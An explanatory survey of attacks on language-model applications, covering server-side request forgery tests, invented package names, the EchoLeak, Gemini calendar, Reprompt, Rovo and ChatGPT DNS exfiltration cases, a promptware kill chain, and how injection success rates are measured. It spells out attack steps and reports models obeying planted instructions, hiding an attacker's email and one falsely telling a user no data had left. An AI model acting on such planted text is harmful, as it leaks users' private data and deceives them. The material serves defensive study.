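Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested only server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to places that outsiders cannot reach. They built TicketOracle, a concert website with an AI assistant whose one tool fetches any web address and returns the contents. The machine that hosts the site also runs an administrative service that accepts requests only from that machine, so the assistant's tool can connect to it but an outsider cannot. The service requires no password, and fetching the right address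 is enough to delete a user.

The attacker, who can use the public chat and write event reviews, supplies the internal address and tries to make the model fetch it. The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded. In the first four columns, the prompt did not restrict which addresses the model could fetch. The last column shows the results for a planted review when the prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others.

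| Model | Check for a running service | Read user records | Delete data | Delete data without a visible reply | Planted review, restricted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
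| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application was identical for every model, so the differences came from the models. Gemini 3 Pro Preview never checked for a running service but deleted data every time. A developer who tested it only with the first kind of request would have thought it safe.

The restricted prompt stopped every direct attack. Attacks using the planted review fell from five successes to none against GPT-oss, but rose from six to ten against Llama. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that hardening the prompt made the attack on Llama stronger, but the increase may be due to text they added to the review to get around the new restrictions.

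The test was also limited because all ten attempts took place in one conversation and so were not independent. Claude's refusals became shorter as the attempts went on. Except for the deletion without a visible reply, an attempt counted only if the model also repeated the result to the user, so a model that made the forbidden request without repeating the result would have scored zero. The experiment compares prompts and models but does not measure the older defences in the first table. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend those defences because they work outside the model and do not depend on it following instructions, which is a good argument for them.

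### Package names that do not exist

In all of these attacks, somebody steers the model's output, but output can also do damage simply because it is wrong. If an employee asks the assistant to remove old orders, the model may write a query that deletes every order. A database account that cannot delete anything prevents both this mistake and a deliberate attempt to delete data. A prompt injection filter would not catch the mistake, because it involves no injection.

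Models that write code sometimes name packages that do not exist, and attackers can exploit these mistakes. Programmers install packages of existing code from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where anyone can register an unclaimed name. An attacker can collect the names that models invent and publish malicious packages under them. A developer who follows the model's suggestion then installs the attacker's code. The attacker never has to contact the developer or send anything to the developer's application.

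Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). It is a variation on typosquatting, in which attackers register common misspellings of real package names.

Joseph Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models name nonexistent software packages, using 576,000 code samples generated with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The researchers collected 205,474 different invented names.

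Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same questions and five newer models, collecting 199,840 responses. In November, he checked the names against the live registries and corrected his earlier results, lowering every model's rate by about a fifth. One reason was that he had counted some import names as inventions, because Python code often imports a package under a different name from the one used to install it.

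| Model | Share of package mentions that were invented | Share of responses with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

The open model in this group, DeepSeek V3.2, does about as well as the others, so the gap that Spracklen's group found between open and commercial models has closed among leading models. But the best commercial models have hardly improved since GPT-4 Turbo scored 3.59% in the older study. GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest share per response partly because it refused or failed to provide code for 31.5% of the questions.

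Small models that people run on their own computers can invent package names far more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39.2% of the packages it named. For Rust code, the figure was 49.1%.

Coding agents that can look up packages may do better than any of these figures suggest. Churilov tested only models answering from memory. His questions had been public since January 2025, so some of the models may have seen them in training, which would make their measured rates too low.

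All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registers one of these could reach users of several companies' models, although not every name is available. For example, four belong to a section of npm that only one organisation can use.

Churilov also checked whether anybody had registered the invented names. He had accidentally left a list of 104 of them public for six months, so he could compare these with the 2,178 unpublished names. One of the published names and 24 of the others had been registered, about 1% of each group. Publication had no visible effect, but with so few names the study could have detected only a large one.

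At least one of the 25 new packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two others were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22. Their owners may include researchers and people protecting the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past. Churilov calls these natural targets, which seems too strong for the 13 where npm has put its own placeholders. A malicious package has appeared under an invented name, but the evidence does not show that the attacker chose the name because a model had invented it, or that a developer installed the package because a model suggested it.

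### What the ordinary remedies leave exposed

The older defences treat the model's output as untrusted input. Each protects one component, so an application that uses the same reply in several components needs several defences.

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Output encoding | The browser running generated text as a script | False statements, and other components that use the same text |
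| Parameterised queries | A value changing the meaning of a fixed query | Queries that the model writes itself, and requests for somebody else's record |
| Restricted database account | Actions that the account has no right to perform | Everything the account may still read or change |
| Isolated execution | Generated code reaching the rest of the server | The data inside the isolated area, and the results the code returns |
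| Limits on network addresses | Requests to internal services | Misuse of the addresses that remain allowed |

Encoding is simple if a reply is plain text, but most assistants also display headings, links and tables, so the application has to let some HTML through. A developer can use a sanitiser, which keeps a short list of harmless elements and removes the rest, but a mistake in that list can let a script through. A link that the sanitiser keeps can still lead the employee to a fraudulent site.

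Parameterised queries work as well as ever if the developer writes the query and the model supplies only a value, such as a surname. They do little to protect Pedro and colleagues' chatbot, because the model writes the command itself. For such applications, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend analysing the structure of each query and allowing only certain tables and operations. A parameterised query would not have protected the shop whose chatbot gave out addresses, because the order number was a valid value that belonged to another customer.

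Pedro and colleagues tested four defences for databases on an online bookshop with about two million reviews.

| Defence | Attacks it stopped | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Account that can only read | All four that deleted or changed data | Negligible |
| Rewriting queries | Both that read other users' data | About 2 milliseconds |
| Putting the user's own data in the prompt beforehand | Both that read other users' data | About 1 millisecond |
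| A second model that checks query results | Both that used planted text | About 0.4 seconds |

In this design, a read-only account does not protect privacy because permissions apply to whole tables, so a chatbot that may read the table of users can read every user's row. Query rewriting prevents this by replacing the table with one that contains only the current user's rows. If user 5 asks for all email addresses, the software changes `users` in the query to `(SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5)`, and the database returns only that user's address. The developer has to list every sensitive table and write the right condition for each.

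A planted job posting made the chatbot deny there were any jobs, and neither defence stopped it. Users are allowed to read job postings, so the query was legitimate and only the answer was wrong. The second model caught this attack, but an attacker can try to inject instructions into that model too. Pedro and colleagues call it a partial defence.

JFrog recommends running generated code in isolation. For the chart feature, the application could run the program in a separate environment that can access only the query results and has no network connection. An attacker could still falsify the chart, and anything the program returns needs the same checks as other output before a browser displays it. Code that has to use the network or the company's files is harder to isolate, because the developer must give it some of the access that an attacker wants.

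Network limits would have protected TicketOracle even with Llama. The model could choose a concert and the application could construct the address, while the network blocks requests to internal services. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also advise that administrative services require a login instead of trusting every request from the same machine. Rules in the prompt are an extra precaution. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) similarly proposes using tools' descriptions to complement fixes to the tools.

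Checking that a package exists before installing it protects against package names invented by the model only until an attacker registers those names. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector that checks PyPI and then uses a classifier to judge the package's name and details. Half of the names it flagged already existed on PyPI, as what they call low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. These packages aren't necessarily malicious, but an existence check would have accepted them all.

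*PackMonitor* (2026) checks package names while the model is writing them. A method that accepts every registered package fails if an attacker has registered a name the model invented. A company can instead allow only packages it has reviewed, but its developers then have to wait for approval of new ones, and a later version of an approved package may still be malicious.

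## How does an attack run from a planted message to stolen data?

To steal data from a language-model application, an attacker needs all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out. Security companies have found this combination in several large commercial products. The best-documented case is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security found in January 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. Although only employees can query Copilot, anyone can email them, and one email was enough to make Copilot send private data to an outside server.

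### EchoLeak from the email to the leak

The attacker first sends an employee a text-only email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) reports that anyone could be the sender. The mail connection is a channel open to strangers, and the mailbox is an untrusted data item. Very little could have stopped the attack at this step, since a company cannot refuse all outside mail. Microsoft had a classifier for injected instructions and a filter for outside links in Copilot's answers, but Aim worded the email and formatted the answer to get past both.

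The email has no effect until the employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot then searches the employee's mailbox, documents and Teams chats, and puts the most relevant passages into the context. The entry points at this step are the functions that read the mailbox and assemble the context.

The attacker does not know what the employee will ask, so the email has to match many possible questions. Aim wrote one long email with sections on subjects such as staff induction and leave, and repeated the instruction in each. If Copilot splits long messages into passages, as most retrieval systems do, each section can match a different question. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics but gives no success rate.

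Copilot could have stopped the attack here by never putting mail from outside in the same context as internal documents. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, recommend this kind of separation. It would make Copilot less useful, because an employee could no longer ask whether a supplier's offer matches the contract on file. They also suggest putting tags around outside text and instructing the model not to follow commands inside them. Tagging would restrict Copilot less, but it would also give weaker protection, since Ye and colleagues found that models respond more to the style of a passage than to its tags.

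Next, the model writes its answer. Its context contains the employee's question, private documents and the attacker's instruction to find the most sensitive information available and put it in a web address. The attacker does not need to know what information the company has, because the model selects it. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation makes the model use data from inside it. He compares it to a Unix program with few rights that gets a more privileged program to fetch files, which is again the confused deputy problem. The attacker's email also contained an instruction not to mention the email, so Copilot's answer gave the employee no reason to look for it.

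The attack could leak anything in the context, including the conversation so far and the documents that Copilot had fetched, but not everything the employee could open. A question about parking would probably expose less than one about a planned merger. The attack would have failed at this point if the model had ignored the instruction, or if a check had removed all outside addresses from the answer, regardless of how the model formatted them.

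The data left when the employee's browser displayed the answer. In Aim's first version, the answer contained a link whose address included the stolen data after the name of the site. Clicking the link sends the whole address to the site's server, which normally logs it, so an attacker who owns the server can read the data there.

Replacing the link with an image removed the need for a click. When a page includes an image from another server, the browser requests the image as soon as it displays the page. The server receives the full address even if it has no such image, and the employee sees at most a broken picture.

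Copilot's page had a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's server was not on the list. But the list included Microsoft's services, and one of them, in Teams, would fetch any web address on request. So the browser contacted Teams, and Teams contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. Aim had first found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but that route worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to the attacker's site.

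The data left Copilot through the display and then passed through the Teams service, which Copilot's developers may not have considered part of their attack surface. Blocking remote images in answers would have stopped the automatic leak, and removing the Teams service from the list would have closed this particular route. Both measures work whatever the email contains, so they are more dependable than the classifier.

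### How new and how serious was it?

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to the timeline in Reddy and Gujral's study, the first repairs came in April, Microsoft completed the fix on its servers in May, and the public learned of the flaw on 11 June. Customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft said no customer had been affected.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the flaw, listed as CVE-2025-32711, has two severity scores on the same ten-point scale. Microsoft gave it 9.3 (critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). According to both records, an attacker needs no account and no action by the user.

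Ravia calls EchoLeak the first "zero-click" flaw in a major AI application, as does Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. The attack needed no click, but the employee still had to ask Copilot something. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection being used to take data from a production system.

That claim is too strong. Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same assistant, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, that let a phishing email make Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The user had to click the link to send the data out, a step that EchoLeak removed.

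### A calendar invitation to Gemini

In January 2026, Miggo Security disclosed an attack on Google's Gemini that did not send the stolen data to an outside server. Gemini can answer questions about a user's Google Calendar by reading the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of events, as Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) explains. The Hacker News describes the attack as follows.

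1. The attacker sends the user an invitation with an instruction in its description.
2. The invitation sits in the calendar until the user asks Gemini something like whether they have any meetings on Tuesday.
3. Gemini reads the user's events to find the answer. It follows the instruction in the description and summarises a day's meetings, including private ones.
4. Gemini creates a new event and puts the summary in that event's description.
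5. Gemini gives the user a harmless reply, and the attacker opens the new event.

The attacker wrote to the calendar, an untrusted data item, by sending an invitation and read from it by opening the new event. The function that reads events was the entry point, and the one that creates them was the exit point.

The measures at the end of EchoLeak would not have helped here, because the attack needed no image, link or unfamiliar website, and the data stayed within Google's own service until the attacker looked at it. Google could have stopped the attack at the start by keeping the descriptions of strangers' invitations out of the context. At step 4, Gemini could have shown the user the full text of the new event and required approval before creating it. A user who had only asked about Tuesday would have had good reason to refuse. If new events had been private by default, Gemini could still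 have created the event, but the attacker could not have read it.

Catching the attack by checking the instruction's wording would have been harder. According to SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*, Miggo attributes the attack's success to an instruction that could plausibly have come from the user. People do ask assistants to summarise their meetings and create events. This request was harmful because an attacker had made it and could read the result.

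The attack also depended on calendar settings. Miggo says the new event was visible to the attacker "in many enterprise calendar configurations". Companies often let colleagues see one another's calendars but show outsiders much less, so the attack may have worked better for an insider or someone with a stolen account than for an outsider. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

### Five attacks and their exits

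The table compares these two attacks with three others. Copilot Personal is Microsoft's consumer assistant. Rovo, from the software company Atlassian, is an assistant that works with Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which stores documents.

| Case | Entry | User action needed | Data reached | Exit | Vendor's response | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email from outside | Ask a question that retrieves the email | Anything in the context | Remote image, requested through Teams | Fixed in May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
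| Gemini calendar | Invitation | Ask about the schedule | Private meetings | New event that the attacker can read | Fixed | None reported |
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | Link containing a prompt | Click once | Personal details, files, past conversations | Web addresses that Copilot opens | Fixed in January 2026 | None reported |
| ChatGPT's code environment | Pasted prompt or customised version of ChatGPT | Paste the prompt or use the customised version | Messages, uploaded files, the model's conclusions | Name lookups | Fixed on 20 February 2026 | Unknown |
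| Atlassian Rovo | Uploaded file or other outside text | Upload the file and ask for help | Jira tickets, Confluence documents, connected sources | Tool that opens web pages; remote images | No fix when disclosed | None reported |

The absence of reported exploitation is weak evidence that nobody used a flaw, because several of these attacks leave the victim little to notice. In the Rovo attack, for example, a user who reopened the conversation found only the suggested changes to their tickets.

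### Web pages that the assistant opens

In Reprompt and the Rovo case, the assistant itself requested the attacker's URL, so neither attack needed the user's browser to load an image. Many assistants have a tool that fetches web pages, and requesting a page sends its full URL to the server, just as requesting an image does.

The Reprompt attack started with a link to Microsoft's genuine Copilot site, which accepted prompts embedded in links. Copilot ran the prompt when the page opened. As Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) shows, Copilot then opened an address on the attacker's server that contained one piece of information, and the page that came back contained an instruction to send the next piece. In the demonstration, the server collected the user's name and location, the time, and a summary of the user's last conversation. The theft could continue after the user closed the tab. Microsoft fixed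 the flaw in January 2026, as TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports, and the business version of Copilot was not vulnerable.

Reprompt is neither clearly direct nor clearly indirect injection, because the attacker wrote the prompt but the model received it as the user's own request. Keeping outside documents away from private ones would therefore not have stopped it. If the application had filled in the request box and waited for the user to press a key, the user would have had a chance to notice.

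In the Rovo case, a user uploaded a guide found online and asked Rovo to organise some tickets. A hidden instruction in the guide caused Rovo to open a web address with the text of tickets and documents attached. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* attributes the leak to Rovo's tool for opening search results, which would open any address the model had composed. The attack worked even in organisations that had turned off web search, because that setting left the tool enabled. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 23 May and published it more than two months later, after Atlassian had stopped replying.

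Blocking one kind of web request does not block the others. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports that Gemini's protections against leaks through images and links did not cover its browsing tool. Data can still leak even if the model is barred from composing web addresses. The Hacker News describes an attack on ChatGPT called ZombieAgent, in which the attacker prepared a set of addresses in advance and the assistant spelled out the data by opening them in a particular order.

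Where the request comes from determines who can detect it. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the first request, so the company had some chance of finding it in its own records. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* contrasts this with ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. An email with hidden text made the agent search the user's Gmail and open a web address containing what it found. That request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers could miss the theft.

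A list of permitted sites doesn't prevent data theft if an attacker can route data through one of those sites or take control of one. EchoLeak got past Copilot's list through a permitted service that forwarded requests. Brodt and colleagues describe a 2025 attack on an assistant from the software company Salesforce, in which the list included an expired domain that anyone could buy for five dollars.

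### Name lookups

Data could leave ChatGPT's code environment by a less obvious route, through lookups in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a website's name into a numeric address. ChatGPT can write and run Python programs in this isolated environment. OpenAI had prevented the programs from contacting outside servers, but they could still make DNS lookups.

A program that looks up a domain name sends it to a server called a resolver. If the resolver does not have the answer, it asks the server responsible for the name's domain. The domain's owner can run that server and record every name it receives. A program can send out a word by encoding it as the first part of a name in the attacker's domain and looking that name up. The isolated environment never contacts the attacker directly, because the resolver passes the name on. A full name can have at most 253 characters, so a long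 document needs many lookups, but a diagnosis or an account number fits in one.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) demonstrates the attack with a customised version of ChatGPT that posed as a doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described some symptoms, and the attacker's server received the patient's name and the model's assessment, which may be worth more to a thief than the laboratory results. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not. OpenAI normally asks for approval before a customised version sends data to another company, but it did not ask here because the data left through a domain name lookup, which the system did not treat as sending data.

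This is an ordinary exit point under Manadhata and colleagues' definition, although Check Point calls it a "side channel". The data leaves in the name being looked up, so the attacker doesn't have to infer it from timing or power use. An inventory of the environment's functions would have revealed this exit point if it had included lookups. Blocking lookups, or answering only those for approved names, would have closed it.

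Answers to lookups can also carry data back in. Check Point used lookups and their answers to send commands to the environment and read the results, without either passing through the model. OpenAI said it had already found the underlying problem itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* states that nobody knows whether attackers had exploited the problem before the fix.

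### Shared records

The Gemini attack is one example of a more general way to get data out. If an assistant can write to a place that the attacker can read, the attacker only has to wait for the data to appear there. Such places can include calendars, shared documents, support tickets and public code repositories. The security company Praetorian found that an assistant could be made to write its hidden instructions into form fields. According to The Hacker News, it concluded that any field, log, database entry or file an assistant can write to is a possible way out for data.

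Data theft through shared records is harder to block than theft through web requests because writing to those records is often the assistant's job. A developer can do without remote images, but a calendar assistant needs to create events. The remaining protections are to control who can read what the assistant writes or to have a person check it first. Ordinary network monitoring offers little help because the request goes to a service the company uses all day.

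### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues argue that "prompt injection" describes only the beginning of attacks like these. They use "promptware" for prompts that behave like malware and divide an attack into seven stages. Security analysts call such a sequence a kill chain, because blocking any necessary stage stops the attack. The last two columns apply the paper's definitions to the two main cases.

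| Stage | Meaning | EchoLeak | Gemini calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the context | Yes, by email | Yes, by invitation |
| Privilege escalation | The model does what its training or instructions forbid | Doubtful | No |
| Reconnaissance | The prompt makes the model find out what data and tools it can reach | Arguably | No |
| Persistence | The instruction survives beyond one response | Yes, in the mailbox | Yes, in the calendar |
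| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions during the attack | No | No |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other users, agents or programs | No | No |
| Action on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | Private data sent out | Private meetings copied |

Persistence is weaker here because it depends on the user asking a question that retrieves the planted text. An entry planted in an assistant's memory can be more persistent if the application adds it to every conversation.

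Brodt and colleagues count four stages in EchoLeak, including privilege escalation, because Copilot automatically mixed outside mail with internal documents. But they define privilege escalation as jailbreaking, which means getting a model past its safety training or its instructions, and Copilot normally mixes documents this way. They do not count reconnaissance, although the model searched its context for the most sensitive item. The Gemini calendar case, which is not in their collection, has three stages by their definitions, or four if the definitions are applied as loosely as they were to EchoLeak.

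The paper uses these counts to argue that attacks are becoming more complex. Of its 36 incidents and studies, those with at least four stages made up none of the 3 from 2023, 7 of the 12 from 2024, and 15 of the 21 from 2025 to January 2026. That makes 22 in total, though the abstract gives "at least twenty-one" and the introduction "at least fifteen". Most of the growth in the share came between 2023 and 2024, and 2023 had only three cases. The share then rose from 58% to 71%, but counting the stages differently in a few cases could erase that rise. The collection also consists largely of demonstrations that researchers chose to publish, so it is better evidence of what is possible than of what attackers usually do.

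### What the comparison with malware explains

The comparison is useful for attacks that continue after the first message, such as Reprompt, which works much like malware that installs a small program and then downloads the rest. An analyst who reads only the original link cannot tell what the attacker took, because the later instructions came from the server. Reprompt is one of only two cases in the collection where the attacker kept control through prompts alone. The other, from 2024, used instructions in ChatGPT's memory to make it repeatedly fetch new commands.

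The usual terms for malware also help describe attacks that spread. In March 2024, researchers demonstrated Morris II, an email worm of the kind Greshake and colleagues had predicted. Once an attacker can run commands in ChatGPT's code environment, these terms apply directly.

Defenders can still prevent data theft after an injection succeeds. In the EchoLeak attack, if the browser had refused to load the image, the attacker would have received nothing automatically, even if Copilot had followed every instruction in the email.

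### Where the comparison fails

Ordinary malware often starts with few rights on a computer and has to gain more. EchoLeak and the Gemini attack did not need to gain rights, because each assistant already had the user's access to the data. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that a model has no accounts or root access in the usual sense, and that an attacker may need only initial access if the model would carry out the request anyway. The term "confused deputy" describes such attacks better than "privilege escalation" does.

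An injected instruction is also less predictable than malware because it works only some of the time. A virus scanner can look for known malicious code, but the text in the Gemini invitation could have been a user's own request, so a scanner may find nothing it can safely block.

The most serious problem with using the kill chain to describe data theft is that it has no separate stage for sending data out. It puts that step under "action on objective", together with fraud, running code and opening windows through a smart-home system. Aim spent much of its effort on finding a way to get data out of Copilot, and this step is the main difference between its attack and Miggo's. The kill chain describes the two attacks in almost the same way, although blocking remote images would have prevented the automatic leak from Copilot but not protected the calendar in Miggo's attack.

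## How often do these attacks work, and how often do they happen?

In tests, prompt injection succeeds anywhere from zero to nearly 100% of the time, depending on the model, the task and the attacker's persistence. Outside the laboratory, researchers have found thousands of instructions planted on public web pages but little confirmed harm.

### How a test counts success

A test of prompt injection usually pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. For the mail assistant, the task might be to summarise a conversation with a supplier, and the goal to forward a contract to a stranger. The tester plants an instruction in one of the messages, runs the assistant and checks whether it forwarded the contract. According to *AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated attacks on agents, a program usually does this check by inspecting the tool calls or the state of the simulated mailbox. Some tests also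 use a language model to judge whether the attack achieved goals that a program cannot check.

Most published success rates come from a small, fixed set of hand-written injections. *AutoPI* points out that such a rate measures only how a model handles that set, and that adaptive attacks have repeatedly overturned the results. For example, in the scanned-document attacks described earlier, searching for better wording raised the success rate on GPT-5.5 from 6% to 47%.

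A developer can also have a company that specialises in attacking models test its model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a test by Gray Swan, which collected 85 realistic sessions of an agent writing code or acting as a personal assistant. For each session, Gray Swan chose a place where any attacker could plausibly have put text of any length, and a goal the agent could complete in a single turn. Its attack program, Shade, wrote an injection for that place, and Gray Swan replayed the session on the model from there.

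This favors the attacker, because the injection is already in the context and does not have to be retrieved first. But the test leaves out attacks that need several turns, such as Reprompt.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* advises caution in comparing models on this test. A model may behave unexpectedly when it continues a session recorded with a different model. Gray Swan also trained Shade against Claude models, so a low rate on another model may only mean that the attacks are less suited to it.

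*INFUSE* (2026) covers more models, 19 in all. It combines 40 long tasks with 56 attack scenarios and reports 41,824 attacks. A substantial fraction succeeded, and greater capability did not by itself make a model more resistant. The models rarely refused an injection explicitly, so a user whose assistant silently ignores a hostile email may never learn of the attempt.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites a recent large competition in which people attacked agents and found vulnerable ones across model families. Attacks did not transfer easily between open models and the leading commercial ones, so an attacker who practises on an open model may do much worse against a commercial product.

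### Rates that cannot be compared

An attack success rate of zero can have causes other than resistance to the attack. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) placed injections at different points in an agent's sequence of tool calls, and none succeeded against Claude Haiku. Rashidi attributes this partly to real resistance and partly to the model's tendency to avoid calling tools. An agent that seldom calls tools has few chances to misuse them, but it may also not be very useful.

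The choice of attack program can double the success rate. In an experiment described in Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026), researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two attack programs on the same 560 tasks against a small model, Qwen3-4B. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. The researchers also attacked small models that they had trained to resist injection, first with ready-made attacks and then with attackers that kept rewriting their text.

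| Attack | Target | What counts as one case | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text at various points in the tool calls | Claude Haiku | One trial | 0% |
| Line in a scanned document, after a search | GPT-5.5 | One of 100 documents, with up to 1,600 attempts at each | 47% |
| RL-Hammer | Qwen3-4B | One of 560 tasks | 33.39% |
| PISmith | Qwen3-4B | One of 560 tasks | 68.75% |
| Ready-made attacks | Small models trained to resist | One attempt | Under 0.5% on average |
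| Rewriting for about 250 tries | Small models trained to resist | One of 40 tasks | Up to 10% |

The rate for ready-made attacks is per attempt, while the 10% for rewriting is the share of tasks on which the attack succeeded after about 250 tries at each. If those tries were independent, 10% per task would correspond to only about 0.04% per try. The two rates also come from different tasks. The researchers chose the 40 tasks for the rewriting attack because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected model, so the 10% applies to tasks known to be vulnerable.

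The same attack can also work well in one setting and badly in another, which a single success rate for a model such as GPT-4.1 would hide. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), one attack was much stronger against several models when the agent worked with GitHub than with the chat service Slack. Another attack often succeeded against GPT-4.1 and Ministral-3-14B but was weak against several other models.

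Some testers aim for high success rates. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* attacks agents that do office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor advertises leading success rates on the best models from every provider, and claims this is the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. Tests like this are good for finding weaknesses, but their success rates do not estimate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed.

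A fair comparison of models would keep the attacker, the tasks and the safeguards the same. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents such a method from a study of 14 models. The method isolates one variable at a time and lets the attacker adapt.

### Why a low rate can still matter

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The earlier example of 50 hostile emails used this formula. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table gives the chance for other success rates and numbers of attempts.

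| Rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8% | 57% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

These figures are too high if the attempts resemble one another. Suppose a hostile email works 10% of the time on one in ten mail assistants and never on the rest, so its average success rate is 1%. If the attacker picks one assistant at random and sends it 100 copies, the chance that any copy succeeds is only about 10%, because nine in ten assistants are immune.

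Attack programs produce much of this repetition. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks, but Help Net Security reports that both PISmith and RL-Hammer tended to reuse one trick across many tasks, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both programs check their attacks for variety, but they compare only the wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A product that withstood thousands of these attacks may therefore have been tested against only a handful of different tricks.

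Attempts also aren't independent when either side learns from earlier ones. The attacker can improve the wording after each failure, and a defender who notices the first few messages can block the sender. Since wording that works on one copy of a product will probably work on others, an attacker can practise on a private account and send the victim only the version that worked.

The average number of successful attacks is the same whether or not the attempts are independent. If an attacker sends 100,000 messages and each has a 0.1% chance of working, the average is 100 successes, even if they come in clusters. A company whose assistant serves millions of people should therefore care about a success rate that looks negligible to any one user.

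Even if n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For example, if an attacker made one attempt in each of 85 sessions, the number that Gray Swan used, and all of them failed, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

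### Instructions planted on web pages

An instruction planted on a web page does harm only if an application reads it, the model follows it, and the result matters to somebody. Field studies mostly count planted instructions, because that is the part outsiders can observe.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web pages for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and got 27,860 matches. The pages made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. More than half of the matches were harmless, such as those in tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. That left 12,075 confirmed injections on 9,676 pages.

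The search for known phrases matched about one page in 120,000, on only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (named web servers) in the sample, though Khodayari and colleagues call this widespread. The true number is higher because the search misses anything worded differently.

| Who put the injection there | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Someone with content on the site, such as a job advertiser | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
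| A user, for example in a comment | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Four fifths of the injections therefore came from the people who run the site. More than half of those were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page and that visitors do not see. User posts, the closest match to the usual picture of a stranger planting text on somebody else's page, account for 1.8%.

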